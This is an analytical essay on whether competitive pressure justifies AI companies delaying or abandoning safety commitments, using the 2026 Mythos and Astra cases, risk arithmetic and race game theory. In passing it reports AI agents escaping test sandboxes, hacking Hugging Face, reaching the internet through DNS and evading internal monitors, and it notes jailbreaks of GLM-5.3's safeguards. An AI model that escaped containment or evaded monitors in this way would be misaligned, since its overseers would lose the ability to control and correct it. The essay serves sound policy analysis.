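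Anthropic ended the general restriction on June 9, when it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the release, according to a later Axios article, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Anthropic had given up about two months of general sales of a model at this level, but it had not obviously lost its lead. In *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz judged OpenAI's next flagship a substantial improvement on its predecessor but still short of Mythos.

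However, restricting a model's release sets a company back less than pausing development. Anthropic could keep improving its models while most customers waited, and it had a version ready for general use by June. The Mythos case shows that a leading company can delay its income from a model for two months, but it provides little evidence about what happens to a company that stops training.

### OpenAI's slowdown over Astra

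Astra is a better test, because OpenAI delayed some training as well as the release and had a written commitment about such models. The slowdown began with a different model. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. According to Constantin, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

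Astra was not involved in the attack, but on August 7 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the model. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and let the rest continue. It also told the White House that it planned to delay Astra's release.

On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a fuller account. After the Hugging Face attack, the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many other tasks involving Astra. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

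OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which required additional compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the compute used for the monitored inference (running a model, including during training and tests). Constantin described this as "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it. If monitored inference took up half of OpenAI's computing power, the additional monitoring would use 10 percent of the total. That is a substantial ongoing use of compute, but a company can sustain it without stopping work.

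The large run restarted on August 28. On September 1 OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer running it. OpenAI believed its safeguards were now good enough for release. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added other layers of protection for requests that got through.

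On September 3, less than four weeks after the first announcement, OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organizations, with wider access to follow within days. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards would sometimes block legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* pointed out that this includes defensive work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own software.

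### How much of the work stopped

The main criticism of the slowdown is that OpenAI stopped only part of its work. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported in August that the company was pausing parts of its work on Astra but would eventually release the model. Other research and work on customer products continued.

OpenAI had committed to halt work on a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Whether its partial pause met that commitment depends on how one reads the commitment. If OpenAI should have treated Astra as Critical from August 7, the partial pause looks like too little, unless the controls it announced that day already counted as adequate safeguards. But at that point OpenAI had concluded only that it could not rule out the Critical level. By the time it confirmed the rating, it believed the safeguards were ready, so the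 requirement for a full halt never clearly took effect.

This reading is defensible, but it leaves a gap in the rule. The company decides when the evidence is strong enough to confirm a rating, and it can build safeguards in the meantime. If it builds them quickly, the public is better protected and the company never has to stop. But a company under pressure could also delay confirming the rating until it was ready to release. Nothing OpenAI published shows that it did this with Astra, and it announced its suspicion within a day of forming it.

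*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for such ratings. OpenAI disputed the report and said that the team remained.

Critics had better evidence after September 20, when an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent questions to a public chatbot. It used DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Kahn (2026) concluded in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security improvements announced in August had been insufficient.

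The new monitoring flagged the agent's behavior within 15 minutes, and staff began to review the alert three minutes later, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). But OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the task. Under the procedure it had announced in August, staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert counted as top priority, OpenAI missed its own target.

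OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1. This pause was broader than the one in August, but again did not affect customers. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (2026) reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* that ChatGPT and OpenAI's developer service were unaffected, and that the company would start a new training run instead of resuming the one in which the incident occurred.

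The large run had restarted only 23 days before the agent got out. OpenAI had judged its research environment safe enough and was wrong in at least one respect. The end of a pause therefore deserves as much scrutiny as the beginning. The error does not show that competitors rushed OpenAI, because a company with no competitors could also have missed a gap in its network controls.

When OpenAI explained the August measures, Pachocki cited rivals' progress as a reason to prepare and coordinate, not to weaken safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* quotes him on a feeling of urgency "to prepare for the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI". He also told reporters that it was important to start building tools for coordinating the pace of development across companies and countries.

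Outsiders could still suspect that rivals affected the timing of the release. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) noted that Anthropic, Meta and Google had all announced updates to their leading models that week. However, OpenAI gave the strength of its safeguards as its reason for the release.

### The framework OpenAI has not yet replaced

OpenAI promised in August to revise its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release and to better reflect what future models could do. It has not yet published a new version. Between October 7 and November 9, its *Safety* news page listed a tool for stopping AI workloads and new rules for its models' behavior, among other items, but no new framework.

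*Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement of November 18, divides a model's life into three stages, which are research, use by OpenAI's staff, and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence of safety falls short. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think it can yet count on a model's alignment to prevent harm. OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

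These measures address the failures of July and September. They do not specify what OpenAI would do if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar protections, so its 2025 clause on competitors remains the only public guidance. For several months, OpenAI has been releasing models near or at its highest threshold under a framework it considers out of date.

### What the delays cost

OpenAI described a "great cost" but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. Gallagher put OpenAI's value at $730 billion earlier in the year, so an expense of that size could hardly have threatened the company. The larger loss was time, and the evidence on that is mixed.

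Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) observed that OpenAI's releases had fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its rivals. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, Astra scored 61.2 at launch, below the 65.7 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. But OpenAI could quote the head of the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests how well models solve unfamiliar problems, who called Astra the best model the foundation had tested. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, within five weeks after the second pause.

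OpenAI thus stayed among the leaders, though not clearly ahead of Anthropic. No one can say how much of the gap was due to the pause, because no one knows how the two companies would have compared without it. Anthropic had also slowed some of its work. After reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, it disclosed that its models had escaped from test environments in three incidents. According to 北京商报, Anthropic then moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and paused non-essential training. OpenAI's experience may therefore understate how far a company would fall behind if it paused while every rival continued at full speed.

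Even so, the Mythos and Astra decisions count against a strong form of the prediction by Hermle and Leicht. Both companies accepted delays of weeks or months to sales or research, and Anthropic did so without a rule that clearly required it. Both remained among the industry's leaders. A company that says competition rules out a delay of a few weeks now has to explain why its position is so much weaker than theirs.

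A pause of years would set a company back far more than a pause of weeks. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and the rival keeps working at the same speed. A four-week pause would leave the company about two months ahead, while a two-year pause would leave it 21 months behind. During the longer pause, it would also have to keep its staff and investors without better models to sell, whereas OpenAI kept its products running and could tell everyone that Astra was coming soon.

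OpenAI also knew how to build the kinds of safeguards that were missing, such as tighter isolation and wider monitoring, even if it did not get them right the first time. Nobody can yet build some other safeguards, such as those at RAND's highest security level. A company waiting for these could not name a release date, and the Mythos and Astra cases do not show that it could wait that long and remain in the lead.

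## Whether holding back would lower the risk

Even if a leading company can wait, whether waiting makes anyone safer depends on what other developers do in the meantime. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume for now that rivals follow the same plans whatever the company does, although in practice they may react.

"Others will do it anyway" leaves four questions open: whether a rival will release a comparable model at all, how soon it will do so, how safe that model will be, and whether the company's own release will replace the rival's or add to it.

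### A worked example

Suppose a company is deciding whether to release a model at the start of a period of T months. The model would carry a monthly risk of catastrophe, a. A rival's model, with monthly risk b, will arrive after t months. If the company has released its own model by then, it displaces a share d of the rival's use, and the rival's risk falls by the same share. The total risk over the period is roughly:

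- aT + b(1 − d)(T − t) if the company releases;
- b(T − t) if it holds back throughout.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the period is 12 months and the rival is 4 months behind. The company's model carries a risk of 0.1 percent for each month it is on the market, and the rival's carries 0.3 percent. If the company holds back, the rival's model is on the market for 8 months and the total risk is 2.4 percent. If the company releases its model, that model contributes 1.2 percent, and the rival's contributes whatever part of the 2.4 percent remains after the company's model displaces some of its use.

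| Share of the rival's use displaced | Release now | Hold back all year | Wait, and release when the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | 3.0 percent | 2.4 percent | 2.6 percent |
| 50 percent | 2.4 percent | 2.4 percent | 2.0 percent |
| 75 percent | 1.8 percent | 2.4 percent | 1.4 percent |

The rival, its arrival date and its safeguards are the same in every row, yet releasing now raises the risk in the top row, leaves it unchanged in the middle row and lowers it in the bottom row. Releasing changes the risk by aT − bd(T − t). This is zero only if the risk the company adds, aT, equals the risk it displaces, bd(T − t), so the existence of a rival is not enough to make it zero.

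In the last column, the company waits to release its model until the rival releases. This avoids the four months in which the company's model would have been the only one available, which lowers the risk by 0.4 percentage points in every row. A late release may displace less of the rival's use than an immediate one. But if an immediate release would displace half of that use, waiting is the worse choice only if a late release would displace less than a third.

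The result also depends on the other inputs. If the rival is eight months behind instead of four, the company's release cannot lower the total risk even if it displaces the rival completely. Departing from a commitment often means leaving out promised safeguards, and the same is true if that doubles the company's own monthly risk to 0.2 percent. The formula also assumes that the rival is certain to arrive. If the chance is only one in two, holding back carries an expected risk of 1.2 percent, while releasing carries 1.8 percent at 50 percent displacement.

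### How soon rivals catch up

The best evidence on timing is about hacking, and it differs greatly between closed models, which a company runs on its own computers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download.

Rivals with closed models have caught up within weeks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute lists Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which both appeared in April 2026, as showing some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has observed. Axios reported in June 2026, in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on key benchmarks.

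Open-weight models have taken months to match closed models at hacking. AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on attacks against simulated networks, including one 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and as well on the long attacks as ones released nearly seven months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

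AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would make the same jump as Mythos Preview. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close about five months after Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks without human help. It produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

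The lag is different on other measures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking. For general ability, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months since January 2026. On CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, GLM-5.3 beat the leading closed models of August. Whether a test is public may be one reason for such differences. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the longer figure may be closer to the truth.

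A company that relies on a short catch-up time should therefore name the rival, the ability, and the test used to measure the lag. AISI cautions that its findings on hacking do not carry over to other abilities, so a lag measured on hacking tests is weak evidence for a company worried about biological weapons or automated research.

### How safe the rivals are

So far, the rivals that catch up fastest have not been the least careful. OpenAI matched Anthropic within weeks, but it gave only a small group access to its Astra model's strongest hacking abilities. Z.ai took about five months and then let anyone download GLM-5.3. A company would be wrong to base its argument on a rival with OpenAI's speed and Z.ai's safeguards, because no such rival exists.

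The safeguards on GLM-5.3 are weak. Fasano and colleagues got past them between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques, which failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this result, but AISI also found that the safeguards on earlier open-weight models hardly impeded its tests. A developer that has published a model's weights also cannot monitor or ban users, or withdraw the model.

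However, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, and gave selected security partners access first. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who pointed out in October that, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to it. This is limited reassurance, because a month is short and victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used. But it is a reason not to assume that the rival poses a very high risk, an assumption that makes a company's own release look better by comparison.

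### Whether a release displaces the rival's

Displacement is the hardest input to estimate, and a company's market share is a poor guide to it. If the danger is misuse, displacement depends on which model would-be attackers choose.

Suppose that everyone who would attack with the company's model would otherwise have used the rival's, once it arrived, with the same chance of success. In the worked example, the company's model then takes over 0.1 percentage points of the rival's 0.3 percent monthly risk, or one third. The total risk is 2.8 percent if the company releases its model and 2.4 percent if it holds back. The difference of 0.4 percentage points is the risk from the company's model during the four months before the rival's arrives. Releasing therefore adds risk even if the rival's model would serve attackers equally well, unless that model is already available.

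To lower the total risk, the company would have to draw attackers away from the rival's model and then stop some of them with its better safeguards. This seems unlikely when the rival's model is free to download, because an attacker whom Claude refuses can use GLM-5.3 instead. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to run. AISI's simulated network attacks cost roughly $85 per run with Anthropic's models, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with a DeepSeek model.

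Suppose the rival is five months behind, as GLM-5.3 was, and the company's release displaces only a tenth of the dangerous use of the rival's model. With the other invented numbers unchanged, the release adds 0.99 percentage points of risk, which is most of the 1.2 points that the company's model carries. The best argument for releasing a model in these circumstances is that its safeguards keep its risk very low, but a company that has just weakened those safeguards can hardly claim that.

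A safer model can more plausibly displace a more dangerous one when the danger comes from accidents, such as a model damaging systems that a business uses it to run. Ordinary customers don't want to get around safeguards. If they choose the safer model, they stop running the more dangerous one, so market share is relevant evidence of whether the risk has fallen.

Climate policy has a similar problem, known as carbon leakage, in which one country cuts its emissions and production moves elsewhere. Leakage is a matter of degree, though Rendall (2015) notes in *Carbon leakage and the argument from no difference* that critics of such cuts often argue that if one country does not emit, another will. If 30 of every 100 tonnes that a country cuts reappear abroad, the cut still lowers global emissions by 70 tonnes.

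### What a delay can buy

A delay can also make the rival's model less dangerous when it arrives, if defenders use the time to prepare. If four months of preparation reduced the monthly risk from that model from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, holding back in the worked example would lower the total risk from 2.4 to 1.6 percent.

The clearest success has been with the Firefox web browser. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that its engineers, who had early access to the model, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Mythos Preview found 271 of the bugs fixed in a single release, 180 of which Mozilla rated high severity. Mozilla had already built a system for checking and sorting AI-generated reports, and more than 100 people contributed code.

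Few projects have such resources. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Anthropic had reported 530 flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who are often volunteers, and they had fixed 75. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) found the low number of fixes suspicious and objected that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without providing the details.

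The number of confirmed fixes has grown only slowly. The security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings in early November and marked 217 as fixed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) later gave 629 confirmed fixes among 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects. Because the two totals differ so much, the share of flaws that maintainers have fixed could be under 1 percent or about 12 percent. Cornelißen points out in *Glasswing* (2026) that outsiders can measure only the open-source work, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own products without announcing them.

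Even a finished fix protects only the people who install it, and it can show attackers where the flaw was. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 18 recent Firefox fixes, the model built 8 working attacks from them. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could do something similar for about $1,000 per attack, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

Secrecy also becomes less valuable as other models improve. In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that from January 2027 the company would normally give software makers 30 days, instead of 90, before it disclosed a serious flaw. It explained that different models were increasingly finding the same flaws, so nobody could expect a flaw to stay private for months. A five-month delay therefore provides less than five months of safety, and most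 of the benefit goes to those who act early.

Anthropic also used the time to improve its own safeguards. In May it wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to the public. In June it released Fable 5 with new safeguards. Simple attacks failed against Claude in the later comparison with GLM-5.3, which is some evidence that the wait lowered the risk from Anthropic's own model.

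These benefits came from restricting a finished model. If Anthropic had stopped training before it built Mythos Preview, it would have had no model to lend to Mozilla. The patching record therefore supports a staged release more than a halt to development. A company considering a halt needs to explain what would improve while it waited.

### Staying at the frontier for the sake of influence

A company might concede that its release adds risk this year but argue that staying at the frontier lets it reduce more risk later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) makes this argument in detail. Anthropic maintains that a company with leading models can learn to make safeguards cheap and practical enough that rivals copy them and lawmakers feel able to require them. It also believes that working with such models makes its warnings more credible. Its examples include methods for testing and improving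 models' behavior that it says other developers now use widely, published defenses against attempts to trick models into helping, and its support for California's SB 53.

Some of this work does not depend on having a leading model. The idea of a frontier safety framework came partly from METR, which has no frontier model. AISI and Epoch AI inform the public about dangerous abilities without building leading models, though they need access to models built by others. Anthropic's work on defenses against misuse more plausibly depends on its position, because it had to run those defenses on real customers' requests at a bearable cost, which an outside laboratory could not easily do. But that required a widely used model, not necessarily the most capable one.

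The relevant comparison is between the influence a company has at the front and the influence it would have a few months behind. Useful evidence would include:

- dated records showing that rivals adopted a practice after the company did, with some account from the rivals of why;
- lawmakers or officials citing the company's results when they wrote a rule;
- a fall in the take-up of the company's methods during periods when its models were behind.

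Anthropic provides some material of the first two kinds in its report, but it mostly asserts its influence without testing whether the same changes would have happened anyway. It does not attempt the third. A fair count would also include any influence that raised risk. Anthropic acknowledges one possible example, that its models speed up other developers, but does not claim to know whether this is good or bad overall.

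The effect would also have to be large. In the top row of the worked example, releasing now produces a total risk of 3.0 percent, compared with 2.4 percent for holding back. To make up the difference within the year, the company's influence would have to cut the rival's remaining risk by a third, on top of any cut the company could have achieved while holding back. A longer period makes this easier, since a safeguard that spreads through the industry may keep working for years, but it also makes the estimate more speculative.

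Anthropic does not treat preserving its position as an absolute priority. In February it judged the risks from its models to be low, so even small benefits could outweigh them, and it expected weighing the benefits against the risks to matter more if the risks rose. A company would be likely to depart from a safety commitment when the risks had risen, and by then it would need much better evidence of its influence than a list of examples.

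### The German bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, shows what can happen when people do not recheck their beliefs about a rival. Many of its scientists joined because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who joined from Britain, thought the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one.

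The fear was reasonable but mistaken. According to *The Early Days of Pugwash*, an article in *Physics Today*, Germany had practically abandoned its project as early as 1942. Rotblat did not know this. At Los Alamos, where scientists were designing the bomb, the work was taking the Americans so long that he doubted the Germans would finish first. But he kept working because he could not rule out a German shortcut, as he recalled in remarks quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*.

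Toward the end of 1944, Rotblat learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project, and he decided to leave the Allied one. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, while most of his colleagues stayed. In *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), he wrote that the reason he heard most often for staying was scientific curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. The majority, in his view, were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

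The argument about Japan was serious, but it differed from the one that had brought many of the scientists to Los Alamos, and it needed its own evidence. A claim about one rival at one time also does not automatically apply to another rival several years later. The absence of a German bomb did not mean that no rival would ever build one, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

AI companies have less excuse for relying on old information, because new estimates of how far behind their rivals are come out every few months, and the estimates change. A company that departs from a commitment because of a rival should name the rival, state what evidence would make it return to the commitment, and look for that evidence on a fixed schedule. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports would be a natural place to do this.

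## How one company's departure changes what its rivals do

In the worked example on risk, the rival's plans were fixed, but AI companies read each other's policies and may change their own in response. If the company's model in that example would displace half of the rival's use, the total risk is 2.4 percent whether the company releases it or holds back. But if the rival reacts to the release by dropping some of its safeguards, and its monthly risk rises from 0.3 to 0.4 percent, the total rises to 2.8 percent. If the rival keeps its safeguards but releases its model two months early, the total is 2.7 percent. A rival may also follow a company's restraint. If the company holds back and the rival responds by waiting two more months, the total falls to 1.8 percent.

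A company that says its rivals will go ahead anyway is predicting how they would respond to its decision. The prediction depends on what the rivals want.

### Two games

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to hold back a dangerous model or go ahead with it. The invented scores below show how each company rates each outcome, counting both its commercial position and its fear of a catastrophe. A's score comes first in each cell. The first game is a prisoner's dilemma.

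| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A goes ahead | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here each company scores higher by going ahead, whatever the other does. If B holds back, A scores 4 by going ahead and 3 by holding back. If B goes ahead, A scores 2 by going ahead too and 0 by holding back. B reasons the same way, so both go ahead and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had held back.

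The assurance game differs only in that each company now likes joint restraint better than going ahead alone.

| Assurance game | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A goes ahead | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A's best choice now depends on what it expects B to do. Let p be the probability, in A's view, that B will hold back. Holding back is worth 4p to A, since A scores nothing if B goes ahead. Going ahead is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is better only if 4p is greater than p + 2, or p is greater than two thirds.

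A departure can change a rival's choice in this game. Suppose B thinks A is 80 percent likely to hold back. Holding back is worth 3.2 to B and going ahead is worth 2.8, so B holds back. If A weakens its policy and B's estimate falls to 60 percent, holding back is worth 2.4 and going ahead is worth 2.6, so B goes ahead. A can then cite B as proof that its rivals were never going to stop. This makes the first premise of the replacement argument true, but B went ahead only because A had already acted on that premise.

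In the prisoner's dilemma, B would have gone ahead anyway. A company that says its departure changed nothing is assuming that its rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the usual description of the AI race does not establish this. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explained that AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but that anyone who slows alone risks defeat. Both statements are also true of the assurance game. The two games differ in whether a company would still want to go ahead if it knew that the others were holding back.

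Having more rivals makes restraint harder even in the assurance game. If a single company going ahead would spoil the result, and A gives each of four rivals an independent 90 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all four hold back is about 66 percent, just short of the two thirds A needs.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), a paper written at OpenAI, lists trust and four changes in payoffs that make restraint more likely in games of this kind. The four changes are a larger gain from joint restraint, a smaller loss from holding back alone, a smaller gain from going ahead alone, and a worse outcome if everyone goes ahead. In the assurance game above, any one of these changes, by a single point, lowers the confidence A needs from two thirds to one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, a one-point change is not enough to make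 holding back the better choice.

Some of these payoffs can be checked against evidence. The delays to Mythos and Astra suggest that a leading company loses less by holding back alone for a few weeks than many people assumed. Askell and colleagues point out that the first company to market does not always do best, because later ones can learn from its research and mistakes.

Real companies deal with each other repeatedly, so they can reward restraint and punish its absence, which makes cooperation easier than it looks in a table with one round. Very fast progress would weaken this effect, because a company that fell behind might never get a chance to respond. In practice, it is also hard to tell whether a company is holding back or going ahead. OpenAI and its critics disagreed about whether releasing GPT-5.3-Codex broke the company's safety framework, and a rival could reasonably have concluded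 either that OpenAI keeps its word or that it doesn't.

### A race in which caution costs speed

In the two games, caution is a yes-or-no choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team decides how much caution to give up for speed.

Each team has a capability, a random number between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The probability that this AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level, and otherwise it causes a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one.

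A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 minus its "enmity" toward a rival if that rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9, and each knows the other's. The stronger team could win with full precautions if the weaker team took them too, but the weaker team would then be tempted to cut its precautions to overtake. The leader must cut its own first to remove that temptation. Armstrong and colleagues show that the leader's safety level settles at the capability gap divided by the enmity between the teams. An enmity of 1 gives a safety level of 0.3 and a 70 percent chance of disaster, while halving the enmity to 0.5 raises the safety level to 0.6 and lowers the chance of disaster to 40 percent.

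The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when the maximum capability is 1.5.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know no one's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25 percent | 50 percent | 52 percent |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0 percent | 33 percent | 30 percent |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70 percent | 75 percent | 75 percent |

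Hostility and extra competitors raise the danger, and, more surprisingly, so does information. A team that knows nothing about its position has to choose one level of precaution for every situation it might be in. A team that knows it is weak can cut corners to make up for it, and a team that knows a rival is close can cut them to stay in front. The middle row, where the teams are less hostile, is an exception because knowing everyone's capability is slightly safer there than knowing only one's own, though knowing nothing is still safest.

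AI companies today are closest to the last column because public tests show roughly where each one stands. A company that justifies a departure by publishing how close its rivals are could therefore make the race worse, even if its figures are correct.

That is not a good reason for secrecy in general, because the information in the model is only about capability. In the assurance game, restraint depends on each company's confidence that its rivals will also hold back, and evidence that a rival is taking precautions raises that confidence. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Anthropic's Risk Reports may have to cover both its safeguards and its capabilities, which would give rivals some reason to trust it but also a reason to hurry if they learn how close they are to catching up.

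The model also assumes a single winner and a single moment of danger, so it fits a race to automate AI research better than it fits the misuse of several AI systems on the market at once. It does show how a small departure can grow. If the race lasts for some time, each team cuts its precautions slightly in response to the others, and all of them can end up at a level of risk that none would have chosen at the start.

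### Whether departures have spread

The broadest survey of the companies' pledges is the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence the institute had collected up to June 3. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached danger thresholds, and that some of them cited conditions about competitors. The reviewers thought these changes had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry.

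Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. This is a reason for caution about the grades, because they depend on judgment. It matters less for the finding about pledges, since anyone can compare the old and new policies. One reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, accused companies of planning to release systems even if doing so is "demonstrably unsafe". That accusation is stronger than the policies support, since OpenAI's clause and Anthropic's rewrite both still attach conditions to going ahead.

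Four companies have moved in the same direction, which looks like imitation. Between October 2024 and February 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each added or broadened an allowance for what rivals do, and each could have read the earlier texts before writing its own.

The same dates also fit a common cause. METR had recommended an escape clause to every developer, so the companies could have taken similar clauses from its proposal without copying one another. They all faced the same political turn against regulation, and their models were approaching difficult thresholds at about the same time. The index describes a parallel case in which the same four companies gave up earlier bans on military work between 2024 and 2026. Armed forces that wanted to buy AI could have persuaded each company separately.

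Publication dates can also mislead about who influenced whom. Karnofsky began pressing for Anthropic's rewrite in February 2025, two months before OpenAI published its clause, so the clause cannot have started the effort. Anthropic cited three difficulties as reasons for the change, and a rival's weakened policy was not one of them.

The index shows that the retreat was widespread, but not that one company's departure caused another's. Better evidence of imitation would be a company's own records showing that it changed its commitments because a rival had, or a change at a company that did not face the shared pressures, but neither has come to light.

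Companies have to apply the same standard of evidence to their good and bad influence on rivals. Anthropic takes some credit for the safety frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted after its own. The evidence is largely the order of events, but the frameworks could also have a common cause, such as the governments that were then asking every developer for a policy. If the order of events is enough to give Anthropic credit, it is also some evidence that when one company weakens its framework, it encourages others to weaken theirs.

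### What Anthropic promises to do if its rivals are careful

A company can try to avoid setting off a chain of departures by tying its restraint to that of its rivals. Anthropic does this in an appendix to its 2026 policy, with three commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

The first applies when Anthropic is in the lead. If it has such a model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must be able to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it can make that argument or no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If the lead is three months, Anthropic is in effect promising at most three months of delay, even if the safeguards would take longer.

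Another commitment applies only if there is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make the same kind of argument about containing catastrophic risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall level of protection, and will delay its own work until it does.

The remaining commitment is weaker, but it is not limited to highly capable models. If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but does not promise to delay anything in the meantime. For example, if OpenAI's rapid cutoff for research models were much faster than anything Anthropic had, and no more expensive to copy, Anthropic would have to try to catch up.

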